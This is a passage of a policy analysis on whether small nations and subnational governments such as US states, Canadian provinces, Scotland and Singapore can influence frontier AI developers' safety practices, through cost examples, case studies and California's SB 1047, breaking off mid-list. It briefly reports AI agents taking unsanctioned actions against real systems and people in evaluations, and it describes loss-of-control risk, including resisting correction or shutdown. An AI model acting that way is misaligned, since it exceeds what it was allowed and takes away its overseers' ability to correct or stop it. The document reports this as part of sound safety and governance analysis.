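# Can Small Nations and Subnational Governments Influence Frontier AI Safety?

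## Who are the small actors, who builds frontier AI, and what would count as influence?

Frontier AI safety is the effort to keep the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day, called frontier models, from causing severe harm. The companies that train these models test them for dangerous abilities, protect them from theft, monitor their use and occasionally withhold one from release. Only a handful of companies do this work, nearly all in the United States and China, but the results affect people almost everywhere.

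Most governments therefore have no direct part in these decisions. US states, Canadian provinces and Scotland have subnational governments, while Singapore is a country where no locally based company trains a frontier model. People disagree about whether governments like these can still change how developers test, secure and release models. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) uses "middle power" for a country or bloc that hosts no frontier developer but still matters as a market or rule-maker. It reports the policy writer Anton Leicht's view that middle powers' domestic rules were never going to constrain frontier development much, and that these countries should work on how people deploy AI instead.

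### Who builds frontier models, and what could go wrong

California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a foundation model is a general-purpose one, which its developer trains on varied data so that people can adapt it to many different jobs. Developers with annual gross revenue above $500 million have extra duties. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* estimates that the law covers about five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

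Few companies build frontier AI, largely because entry costs so much. *Leading AI companies*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs were almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. China also has serious developers, but its six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* uses Epoch AI's database of notable models and finds that the United States and China account for nearly all estimated frontier training compute. France and Canada are the borderline cases. France's Mistral AI and Canada's Cohere train general-purpose models, but Schwab and colleagues put both below the threshold of 10^26 training operations.

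Safety work at these companies concentrates on a few severe risks. One is "uplift", where a model gives a novice real help towards making a biological, chemical or other mass-casualty weapon. In 2025 several companies released models with added safeguards because they could not rule this out in their own tests. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, it remains uncertain how much such abilities raise the danger in practice, because the weapons are hard to produce. Models can also help attackers break into computer systems, and this ability spreads to open-weight models, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimates that these trail the best closed models in cyber skills by only six to seven months.

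The remaining worry is loss of human control, in which a system resists correction or shutdown, or acts outside its instructions. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a public body that tests advanced models, recorded nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems or people. Two frontier developers published similar accounts that month. As Schwab and colleagues point out, training builds such capabilities into the model, so they are present in every product that runs on it. A government that regulates only the chatbot in its own hospitals does not change the underlying model's capabilities.

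### What each government may legally do

A lever is any power that can change a developer's costs or choices. Governments hold very different levers, depending first on their constitutions.

| Power | US state | Canadian province | Scotland | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General safety law for AI companies | Yes, unless federal law displaces it | In part; trade and criminal law are federal | Largely no | Yes |
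| Liability for harm | Yes | Yes | In part; London decides on products and consumer services | Yes |
| Company law | Yes, for companies incorporated there | Only for companies with provincial purposes | No, except charities | Yes |
| Public purchasing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Planning permission for data centres | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Electricity | In part | Yes, for generation | No | Yes |
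| Treaties | No | No | No | Yes |

Among non-sovereign actors, American states have the most legal authority. They hold the police power, which *Police Power* (Center for the Study of Federalism, 2006) defines as a state's inherent and general authority to make laws for the health, safety and welfare of its citizens. A state legislature therefore needs no special grant of authority to regulate AI. *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) lists civil rights, education, public health and consumer protection among the subjects states have traditionally governed under this power. The federal Constitution limits the power, and a valid federal law can preempt, or displace, a state law on the same matter.

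State courts, like state legislatures, can influence AI developers. Negligence law, which makes people pay for harm they cause by carelessness, is mostly made by state judges. Courts can apply it to AI developers without a new statute, according to an article in the legal publication Lawfare.

Company law, by contrast, depends on where a company is incorporated, not where it has offices. That state's law governs the company's internal affairs, including how courts review what its directors do, as Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware’s Status as the Favored Corporate Home* (2024) explains. Delaware is tiny, but two-thirds of the Fortune 500 are incorporated there. OpenAI began there as a nonprofit corporation in 2015, which gave Delaware's attorney general a say when the company wanted to restructure. But a company can move its incorporation. SpaceX, which owns the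 frontier developer xAI, moved its own to Texas, and some shareholder groups have urged OpenAI and Anthropic not to follow, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Pushed to Stay in Delaware* (2026). Those groups want to keep shareholders' access to the courts and are not motivated by AI safety, so they can't be relied on to defend Delaware's influence over AI safety.

States are also customers. In *Reeves v. Stake* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court let South Dakota reserve cement from its state-owned plant for its own residents during a shortage. The Constitution's Commerce Clause limits states' ability to favour their own residents when they regulate trade, but South Dakota was acting as a trader. By the same reasoning, a state has wide freedom to choose which AI companies it buys from and on what terms.

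A Canadian province has narrower but still substantial powers. The *Constitution Act, 1867*, in the Government of Canada's *The Constitution Acts, 1867 to 1982*, gives provinces exclusive authority over "property and civil rights", hospitals, and sites that generate electricity. "Property and civil rights" covers all of private law, including property, contracts, torts and trusts. The Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Property and Civil Rights* (2019) notes that some commentators call it the "real residuary power" in the constitution. Ontario or Quebec could therefore write its own liability rules for AI, decide which AI tools its hospitals may use, and set conditions on building the power stations that data centres need. The federal government has authority over trade and commerce, the criminal law, and telegraphs and other works that cross provincial borders. A province that tried to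 license frontier models themselves would probably face a challenge under the trade and commerce power.

Scotland's position turns on a list. The Scottish Parliament may legislate on anything that the UK Parliament did not reserve to itself in 1998, a model that an official statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) describes as "retained powers". Public purchasing, land-use planning and most private law do not appear among the reservations, so they belong to Edinburgh. But Schedule 5 of the *Scotland Act 1998* (1998), which holds the list, covers most of what a frontier safety law would need:

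- product safety and product liability
- consumer protection, including the safety of services supplied to consumers and liability for them
- data protection
- telecommunications, internet services and encryption
- national security and international relations
- the creation and regulation of companies, though not of charities

Powers that affect AI are divided between Scotland and the UK, sometimes oddly. A Scottish business that suffers loss through a developer's carelessness could sue under Scots law, which the Scottish Parliament can amend, but the UK Parliament sets the rules on defective consumer products. Scottish authorities can refuse planning permission for a data centre, but electricity generation and supply are reserved to the UK Parliament. The Scotland Act also reserves the UK-wide research councils, though nothing in that entry stops Scottish ministers from paying for safety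 research out of their own budget. Frontier AI has both a UK and an international impact, and the Scottish Parliament's *Devolved and Reserved Powers* gives either kind of impact as a reason the UK Parliament keeps some issues to itself.

Singapore has none of these problems. It can pass a liability law, license data centres, regulate personal data and sign treaties without another government's permission. But it has only about six million people, so a developer could give up its market with little loss, unless following Singapore's rule everywhere were cheaper (the effect known as regulatory spillover). Singapore can tax a developer's local office and local sales, so Schwab and colleagues overstate slightly when they write that middle powers must govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax". Even with its legal freedom, though, Singapore has no comparable power over the parent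 company.

### Why California is a special case

California is also a subnational government, but it differs from the others in most respects. It has the largest economy of any US state. The State of California's *Executive Order N-6-26* (2026) reports that 33 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there. However, the governor has reason to flatter the state, and a count of private companies excludes Google and Meta but includes many firms that train no frontier model. The locations of the main developers' headquarters are better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic are in San Francisco, and Google and Meta are a short drive south. Google DeepMind runs its research from London, but its parent company is Californian. Of the five developers that Brookings names, only Microsoft has its headquarters in another state.

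A developer that disliked Singapore's rules could stop selling there, but one that disliked California's would have to give up a market of some 39 million people, and its staff, offices and executives would still be within reach of Californian courts. Employees who see something alarming are likely to live in California and have its legal protections. The companies' presence in the state also works against regulation, because they are large taxpayers and employers with an obvious interest in lobbying the state government.

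Success in California is therefore little evidence that Scotland could do the same. A failure would be more informative, because a measure that doesn't influence developers in California is unlikely to work in Scotland or Manitoba. Delaware is an exception to this reasoning because its influence comes from developers being incorporated there, which doesn't require a large market or their headquarters.

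### Three levels of influence

Influence on safety means that a developer does something it would not otherwise have done, or continues something it would otherwise have dropped. Much writing on middle powers focuses on a different aim, national independence. The Chatham House paper *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends specialising in part of the AI supply chain, aligning with one superpower, sharing sovereignty with other countries, or hedging by using AI from several countries. Any of these might serve a country well without changing how a developer such as OpenAI tests its models for safety.

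Developers can change at three levels:

1. **What they publish or sign.** This covers safety frameworks (a developer's public account of how it tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them), incident reports, voluntary pledges and agreements with officials.
2. **How they test, secure and monitor models.** A developer might run harder weapons tests, give outside evaluators real access, protect its model files better against thieves, or watch more closely for misuse.
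3. **Whether and when they train or release a model.** It might postpone a launch, restrict a model to vetted users, or abandon a training run.

The burden on the developer generally rises from the first level to the third. The likely effect on risk follows the same order only roughly, since a two-week delay before a launch may reduce risk less than a permanent improvement in security.

The first and second levels are easy to confuse. A framework that promises strong protection for model files is a publication, so it counts at level 1. It becomes evidence for level 2 when an auditor, an outside tester or a whistleblower confirms that the protection exists and is new. Level 3 is hard to establish because companies usually don't disclose their reasons for choosing a release date, even though the date itself is public.

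Few middle powers have tried to impose duties at level 2. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union but not the United States, and found that only 22 percent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. The mapping covers only what the law requires, which can differ from what developers do. A developer might let a foreign institute test a model that no statute requires it to share, or might publish what a statute demands and change nothing else.

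### Telling cause from coincidence

If a developer publishes a safety framework three months after a state passes a law requiring one, the law may have caused it, or the developer may have planned it already. Brookings notes that frontier AI governance rested largely on voluntary commitments before SB 53, and a legislature that writes existing practice into law will see near-perfect compliance without having changed what anyone does. A law may also have an effect before it passes, because companies often adjust while a bill is still pending.

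Other governments also put pressure on these companies. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's threshold is ten times higher, so any model that exceeds it also exceeds the EU's. The EU has a Code of Practice for these models, and Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that its safety measures apply to the model itself, which would make it costly for signatories to keep a different version for each market. If that is right, the content of a developer's filing in California may be largely due to the EU.

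Better evidence ties a change to one particular government. A law's wording can help. SB 53 attaches its duties to "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", and neither term has a direct counterpart in the EU regime, so a European rule cannot easily explain a report that a company files under those headings. Comparing companies is more useful. If developers above the $500 million line change their testing and those below it do not, the law is more likely to be the cause, although with only five to eight companies in scope, researchers will always have to compare individual cases rather than rely on statistics. It also suggests the law had an effect if a practice lapses after a court suspends the rule behind it, or if companies covered by a law keep a practice that their uncovered rivals drop. Internal emails and sworn testimony would be stronger evidence still, but they rarely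 become public outside lawsuits.

A company's own explanation of a decision is some evidence of influence, particularly when the company has just reversed a plan. OpenAI had proposed a restructuring that would have confined its nonprofit parent to charitable work. In May 2025 it announced that the nonprofit would keep control, and it credited "constructive dialogue" with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, as Lawfare recounts. OpenAI had a motive to please these two officials, whose goodwill it needed, and it thanked "civic leaders" in the same sentence. But Delaware's attorney general gave a matching account in Delaware News (2025), describing a long and intensive negotiation that ended with OpenAI's commitment to a structure in which safety and security have "primacy". Together, the reversal, the officials' legal authority over the plan, and the matching accounts are much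 stronger evidence of influence than timing alone. The change belongs at level 1 because a commitment about who governs a company does not yet alter how that company tests a model or when it releases one.

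## Why would a developer obey a market it could leave?

A developer could leave a market as small as Singapore's at little cost. The main reason to think the government of such a market could still influence the developer is regulatory spillover, which happens when maintaining one version of a product costs less than maintaining two.

### How one market's rule spreads

The political scientist David Vogel described the pattern in the 1990s and called it the California effect. California set tighter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and manufacturers met them because Californians bought so many cars. Other states then adopted the same limits. Carmakers that already met the strict standard had little reason to oppose it elsewhere and some reason to want their competitors held to it.

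Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, applied the idea to Europe. In *The Brussels Effect*, she called the EU the only jurisdiction that could exert this kind of influence alone across several areas of law, from antitrust and privacy to health and the environment. The EU needs no treaty or sanctions to do this. According to Columbia Law School's *The Brussels Effect*, companies that want to trade with the EU must either follow one set of standards in Europe and others elsewhere, or follow a single set in every market.

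Bradford's theory has five conditions, and a small government fails the first of them immediately:

- The market is large enough that companies don't want to lose it.
- The government has the staff, expertise and penalties to enforce its rules.
- It has the political will to write strict ones.
- The rule applies to something that can't move away. Consumers stay where they live, whereas capital can go elsewhere. A country that regulates what companies sell to its residents is therefore in a stronger position than one that regulates training runs on its soil.
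- The company can't cheaply split its product or conduct by market.

Spillover can mean that companies change their behaviour everywhere or that other legislatures copy the law, and either can happen without the other. Few countries have copied the EU's AI Act. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that Peru had passed laws echoing it and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. That is disappointing for Brussels, which had promoted the Act as a global standard. *Brussels effect or experimentalism* traces that hope to Bradford's and Vogel's work. Even without such copying, a developer could still apply European rules worldwide.

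In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) expected some of this and thought it particularly likely at large US technology companies with systems that the AI Act calls "high-risk", a category based on what a system is used for. But their report came out a few months before ChatGPT, and a prediction about high-risk uses may not hold for rules about frontier models.

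### A worked example

Suppose a developer has revenue of $20 billion a year, of which 0.3%, or $60 million, comes from one small country. The numbers are invented, but the proportions are plausible. If the country's government makes a demand, the developer can comply everywhere, comply only in that country, or leave and give up the $60 million. If it cares only about money, it takes the cheapest option.

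| Demand | Cost of complying everywhere | Cost of complying only there | Cost of leaving | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write and file safety documents | $5 million | $5 million | $60 million | Comply |
| Change the model itself, with no local version possible | $500 million | Not possible | $60 million | Leave |
| Same change, but a local filter would satisfy the regulator | $500 million | $10 million | $60 million | Split the product |

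The documentation duty succeeds easily. The change to the model fails, and it would fail even if the regulator were competent and right about the danger. In the last row, the government gets the change it asked for at home, while everyone else gets the old model. That may be fine if the worry is what local teenagers see on their phones, but it doesn't help if the worry is that somebody abroad will use the model to build a weapon.

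For the developer to make the $500 million change rather than leave, its sales in the country would have to exceed $500 million, or 2.5% of its revenue. This calculation overstates small countries' leverage because it counts revenue rather than profit. If half of each dollar goes on the computing needed to serve customers, leaving costs the developer only $30 million and the break-even share rises to 5%.

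A developer could recover the cost of a one-off change by selling in the country for long enough, but at $60 million a year that would take more than eight years, and developers replace their models far more often than that. Complying makes more financial sense if the work carries over from one model to the next, as better security would, or if other countries make the same demand, since nine markets of this size are together worth $540 million a year.

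A developer's fourth option is to ignore the rule. Suppose the regulator has a 10% chance of catching a violation and can impose a fine of $20 million. The expected penalty is $2 million, less than the $5 million that the documents cost, so the developer has no financial reason to meet even the easiest demand in the table. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, the expected penalty is $10 million and the developer complies. This is why Bradford's theory includes enforcement capacity as well as market size. A small country can't do much about its size, but it can build enforcement capacity by hiring people who know how to read a safety report.

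Developers also consider precedent. A developer might refuse a small country's demand, even one that would cost little to meet, because it expects fifty larger countries to ask for the same thing. Or it might accept for that reason, if it would rather settle the wording early with a friendly regulator. Weighing the cost of complying against the value of the market doesn't work for California, where most of the developers are based.

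### Can a developer split an AI model by market?

The middle and last rows of the table differ only in whether a local version is possible, and people who study AI rules disagree on whether it is. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides.

Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, argued in April 2026 that companies can split AI compliance by market in a way they couldn't split data protection. To meet the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), companies rebuilt the systems that store and process personal data. Once they had paid for that, they had no reason to run a weaker parallel system for other countries. An AI company can offer the same trained model everywhere and vary the risk assessments and disclosures, giving European customers the full set of documents and others the minimum. Producing two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model.

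Iradukunda, writing for the ILINA Program in October 2025, makes the opposing argument that the EU's Code of Practice applies to the model itself and so becomes the worldwide baseline for companies that sign it.

They disagree less than they first appear to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where rules may eventually require changes to the model itself, though he thinks the EU could shape practice only if it specifies those changes early enough. The answer surely also varies with the measure. Companies can easily vary filters and refusals by country, and they already switch features on and off this way. Confidential filings can also stay with one regulator, but a published report is available everywhere. If a developer tests whether its model helps people make biological weapons, the result holds in every country. Security is the clearest example of a measure that can't be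 limited to one market, because a thief who copies the model's files from one data centre has the whole model.

The measures that matter most for severe risks are therefore mostly hard to split. This only partly helps small governments, because a developer that can't confine a measure to one country has to weigh its full worldwide cost against sales in that country. Singapore, unlike the EU, can't demand an expensive measure of this kind. Its best chance is with demands that are hard to split and also cheap, such as one more test before release or a fortnight's access for an outside evaluator.

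In *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, Christoph (2026) suggests that the EU could make such demands even easier to meet by requiring every developer's report to include a standard summary of its evaluations. The summary would cover the version tested, the access evaluators had, the methods they used to draw out dangerous abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards they checked. A regulator in Tokyo or Canberra could then judge from the summary whether the testing was good enough, without repeating it. If each country invents its own template, the developer has to prepare a separate package for each and has more reason to skip the smaller markets.

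This would help a small country get information, but most of the influence would belong to Brussels, which would have set the questions. It also relies on qualified evaluators and standard testing methods. Christoph points out that there are few such evaluators, and that the methods are changing faster than anyone can standardise them. According to Schwab and colleagues, the Code also binds only the companies that sign it.

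GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examined 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation. The main obstacle was data protection law, especially where companies had trained on personal data. There were more problems with features involving images, audio or video than with text.

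So companies do hold products back, even from the EU, a bloc of 450 million people, but they rarely withhold anything important for long. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model of the day. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus while it was in first place, though software developers there could use it from the start. In the first five months of 2026, no publicly released model arrived late or failed to arrive in either market.

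The comparison between the EU and the UK is useful because their data protection laws are similar. The EU is the larger market, yet it had more delays. GovAI thinks the likely reasons are more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applied to language models. Uncertainty seems to have been part of the burden of selling in the EU, and a small regulator could avoid imposing it.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed anything. This suggests, but only weakly, that safety duties are light enough for developers to accept, because the Act's duties on general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period studied and the EU could not enforce them until August 2026.

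### The case that middle powers should stop trying

Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, thinks the whole approach is a mistake. He accepts that a rule about market entry is legally different from a rule about development. But he says the distinction hardly matters if a vital market's entry conditions force a company to change how it builds models, and that everyone in Washington can see when this is happening.

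Leicht first claims that it doesn't work. The AI Act is unpopular and the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing it. He concedes that the safety chapter of the Code of Practice is "a very effective implementation tool", but doubts that the EU would enforce it once it became burdensome, because a developer could call on the US administration for help. He also doubts that the Code's transparency rules add much to California's SB 53. He thinks international agreements work even less well, because no US government will let other countries decide what it does about AI.

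Leicht also thinks the strategy gets less effective over time. Using a consumer market to govern foreign companies works best the first time, when mid-level officials can settle the details and companies adjust before politicians notice. The GDPR benefited from this, but AI rules no longer can, because governments now treat AI as a matter of national power and the United States watches closely for foreign rules that affect its technology companies.

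Leicht's second claim is that trying does harm. American safety advocates have to defend themselves against the charge of importing European regulation. Advocates in middle powers ask their governments to use scarce bargaining power on a benefit to the whole world, and officials worried about jobs and security stop listening. Leicht would rather those advocates worked on defences against misuse, the economic shock from AI and keeping the international order stable. Middle powers can do something about these problems, and he thinks safety advocates have expertise that few others there can offer.

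The worked example supports part of this argument. A small country that demands an expensive change to a model won't get it. A larger one may have enough leverage over the developer, but the US government may then discourage enforcement by threatening tariffs or other retaliation. Bradford's five conditions don't account for a home government that retaliates on its companies' behalf.

But Leicht's argument is strongest against burdensome rules, and a government can ask for less. A developer is unlikely to appeal to the White House over a $5 million documentation duty when complying costs less than lobbying. His concession about the Code also supports this. If its safety chapter works well until it becomes costly, then outside pressure works for some range of demands, and the practical problem is to find the limit of that range.

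If, as Leicht's comparison suggests, California's SB 53 already supplies most of the transparency that Europe worked so hard for, then a subnational government has achieved something he considers out of reach for middle powers. That doesn't help Scotland, but it does suggest that being outside national government isn't the decisive weakness.

Leicht's claim about credibility is harder to judge. It rests on Leicht's own observation of the politics, and Leicht cites no polling and no case in which a government ignored good advice on AI because the advisers had once backed frontier regulation. The claim may well be true, but it would apply much less to state legislators in Sacramento or Albany, who can't be accused of regulating American companies from abroad.

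Leicht does allow, in *The Awareness Gap*, that middle powers have some hold over AI development. He mentions export controls on the Dutch company ASML's chipmaking machines, and regulation in enough countries to cut developers' revenue and discourage investment. He describes these as moves a country might make in desperation, and worries about the instability they would cause. Both would be attempts to slow AI down, a much blunter aim than getting a developer to run a better test.

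### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Middle powers mostly haven't tried to constrain frontier developers, according to the best evidence so far, the mapping by Schwab and colleagues.

Five researchers spent June and July 2026 reading laws, decrees, official guidance, strategies and bills from nineteen countries and the EU. They included a document if it defined general-purpose AI or contained provisions aimed at risks specific to it. They sorted each relevant provision into one of four areas: assessing large-scale risks; evaluating models and verifying claims about them; prohibiting uses or abilities and watching for breaches; and reporting serious incidents. Where a full search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. Outside experts checked the results for every country.

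The study's final set contained 101 documents and 382 provisions. Sixteen jurisdictions were active in at least three of the four areas according to the abstract, but fifteen according to the conclusion. Of the 382 provisions, 85 (22%) were in binding law, and the EU and Brazil had more than half of those. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had no binding provisions.

Evaluation is the clearest example of this pattern. Of the 136 provisions on it, six were binding and 90 allowed organisations to assess themselves. Just two documents, one from the EU and one from the UK, included tests of whether a model gives people real help towards causing serious harm. Most provisions named a kind of test without defining a failing result.

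South Korea may be an exception to the finding that only the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models. The body of the paper lists Article 30 of Korea's AI law among the binding provisions that apply to whoever built the model. Either way, very few jurisdictions require evaluations, and no developer outside the EU's reach has a binding duty to report serious AI incidents.

Singapore is typical of the voluntary approach. Its government has published detailed testing toolkits, including one that names specific technical attacks to try, but no company has to use them. The government's firmest commitment is to test frontier models itself. Eleven jurisdictions now have a public body that evaluates models, but only the EU's AI Office can act on what it finds. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, tests models that companies choose to submit and can't order changes to them.

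The mapping covers few subnational governments, and none in North America or Scotland. Among those it covers, the Dubai International Financial Centre, a free zone with its own data protection rules, produced the only binding provisions in the United Arab Emirates. New South Wales requires its agencies to use a framework to assess whether an AI system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception. This comes closer to frontier safety concerns than most national laws do, but the framework applies to agencies that use AI, not to the companies that train it.

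Schwab and colleagues conclude that these jurisdictions have already made the shift Leicht recommends, because most of their provisions deal with how people use AI. Leicht may be right that a binding safety duty from a small country would achieve nothing, but his prediction is largely untested because hardly any small country has imposed one.

Governments may also influence companies without binding law. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies take ministry guidance to mean "obey". In Chile, the consumer agency recommended that companies be open about their use of AI, and businesses resisted at first. According to an expert there, chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI. Both accounts rest on a single interview, and the Chilean change cost little and was made by businesses using chatbots, not by frontier developers. Still, a market of about 20 million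 people got a result from a voluntary recommendation.

### What companies changed when regulators blocked or threatened them

A few regulators have gone further than guidance and cut off a product, or threatened to. In the earliest well-known case, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' personal data. The authority objected that OpenAI had given people too little information, had no clear legal basis for training on their data and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

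The authority then published a list of conditions, and the service returned on 28 April. By then OpenAI had expanded its privacy notices, given people across Europe a form for objecting to the use of their data in training, and added an age confirmation for users in Italy. The same week it gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The timing suggests that Italy influenced that decision, but other European regulators were also asking questions, and customers wanted the setting anyway.

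OpenAI left Italy, found that it could meet the demands, and returned with a version partly specific to Italy. Italy had more leverage than its market alone would suggest because it was applying a law shared by every EU country, so OpenAI could expect the same complaint from the others. The changes concerned privacy and children's access, and none affected how OpenAI tested its models for severe risks.

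Ireland's case concerned the training of a model more directly. X, then a separate company from the developer xAI, was using its users' public posts to train xAI's chatbot Grok. In August 2024 Ireland's Data Protection Commission went to the High Court to stop X from using posts by people in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. X agreed within days to suspend its use of posts collected between 7 May and 1 August, and made the commitment permanent in September.

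Ireland has only about five million people, but X had its European headquarters in Dublin, which made the Irish regulator its lead supervisor under the GDPR for the whole EU. Delaware has a somewhat similar position in company law. The result was narrow because X could leave out one set of European posts and keep training on other people's. In April 2025 the regulator opened a new inquiry into the use of Europeans' posts for Grok. The undertaking protected people's data but had no bearing on what the model could do if misused.

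The Grok image scandal of January 2026 involved much graver harm. Users had been getting Grok to produce sexualised images of real women, and of children, from ordinary photographs. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. Their blocks may not explain what the company did next.

The order of events makes that doubtful. On 9 January, before Indonesia or Malaysia blocked Grok, X restricted its image generation on the platform to paying subscribers. The UK's communications regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January. California's attorney general announced another on the 14th, and on the same day X said it would stop Grok from editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing, including for paying users. By then the European Commission had also ordered X to keep its internal documents about Grok. Because all of this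 happened within a week, nobody outside the company can say how much Indonesia and Malaysia contributed. The UK and California probably mattered more, because the UK could fine the company up to a tenth of its worldwide revenue and California could sue it at home.

The two countries can more plausibly claim credit for the assurances they received afterwards. Malaysia restored access on 23 January, after X added safeguards. Indonesia did so conditionally on 1 February, after the company described its measures in a letter. X also said that it would block the generation of such images where they were illegal, which is almost exactly the split product in the worked example. The safeguards addressed a serious and widespread abuse, but not catastrophic risk as the American state laws define it, and a filter on images of undressed people does nothing about weapons or cyberattacks.

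Canada's dealings with OpenAI in 2026 were closer to frontier safety. They began after a shooter killed several people in February in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. It then emerged that OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 over violent content. Staff had considered telling the police but decided that the case didn't meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent threat.

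The federal AI minister, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa and said all options were open, including legislation. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, publicly criticised the company and pressed for an apology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised in a letter to the town. Before the end of February, OpenAI had told the Canadian government it would refer more cases to the police, set up a direct contact with Canadian police and get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts.

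Neither government had a law requiring any of this or threatened to block ChatGPT, and Canada's market is too small for such a threat to have frightened OpenAI. But the changes were a small burden, and OpenAI could not have defended refusing them after a mass shooting anywhere, including in the United States. It may already have been making some of them. Still, OpenAI addressed its commitments to a Canadian minister, days after a meeting that the minister had demanded, so the evidence that Canada caused the changes is much stronger than the evidence for Indonesia's or Malaysia's influence in the Grok case. It's harder to separate the province's part from Ottawa's. Eby had no regulatory power over OpenAI that he could readily use, but he could speak for the victims' community with an authority that no federal minister had.

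These commitments concern how a developer monitors misuse and responds to it, so they belong at level 2 if OpenAI has carried them out, and at level 1 until someone outside the company confirms that it has. OpenAI made them in response to violence by one person with conventional weapons, but the same staff and systems would have to detect a user seeking help with a pathogen, and the same threshold would determine whether anyone called the police.

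## What would California's SB 1047 have done, and why was it vetoed?

Canada got its commitments from OpenAI by summoning the company after a mass shooting. California, where most frontier developers have their headquarters, could write duties into law beforehand. In 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by the San Francisco state senator Scott Wiener, which would have set conditions on how companies could train, secure and release their largest models. It would have been the first AI safety law in the United States, and it covered security and testing (level 2) and release (level 3) as well as publication (level 1). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

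### Which models the bill covered

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), in the version that reached the governor, covered a new model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. Developers estimated the cost themselves, but their estimates had to be reasonable.

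The bill set lower thresholds for fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on extra data. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model, with all the duties that involved. Both thresholds had to be met, though some accounts of the bill give only the dollar figure. From 2027, the state's Government Operations Agency would have revised the operation thresholds every year. It could not have changed the dollar thresholds, which would have risen only with inflation.

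The duties concerned "critical harm", which included:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- harm on the same scale from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a person did it

Other harms of similar gravity also counted. Harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere did not.

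### What a developer would have had to do

Before training started, the bill would have required a developer to secure the model against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated, well-funded attackers, to be able to shut it down, and to write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. The developer would have had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full text on request.

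The shutdown duty became known as the "kill switch", but it was less powerful than that name suggests. A "full shutdown" meant stopping the model's training and every copy or derivative that the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded or stolen. The bill didn't let state officials order a shutdown directly, although the attorney general could have asked a court for an order. The developer would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or power company that depended on the model.

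Before releasing a model, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause critical harm and keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests. It would then have had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the bill would have prohibited the developer from releasing the model or using it internally for anything except training, evaluation and legal compliance.

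Other duties would have continued after release. From 2026, an independent auditor would check compliance every year, and the developer would have to publish a redacted version of the auditor's report. The chief technology officer or someone more senior would have to sign an annual compliance statement. The developer would also have 72 hours to tell the attorney general about any safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds) or a critical failure of its controls, that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

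SB 1047 would have barred retaliation against employees who took concerns about dangerous models to the attorney general or the state's labor commissioner. The protection would have extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. It would have applied even if the model was too small for the rest of the bill to cover and the employer had broken no law.

### Duties on companies that rent out computing power

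SB 1047 would also have put duties on the operators of large computing clusters, defined as those with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10^20 operations per second and fast enough connections between machines. At that speed, 10^26 operations take a million seconds, or about twelve days, though real training runs never reach the theoretical maximum.

When a customer used enough computing to train a covered model, the operator had to:

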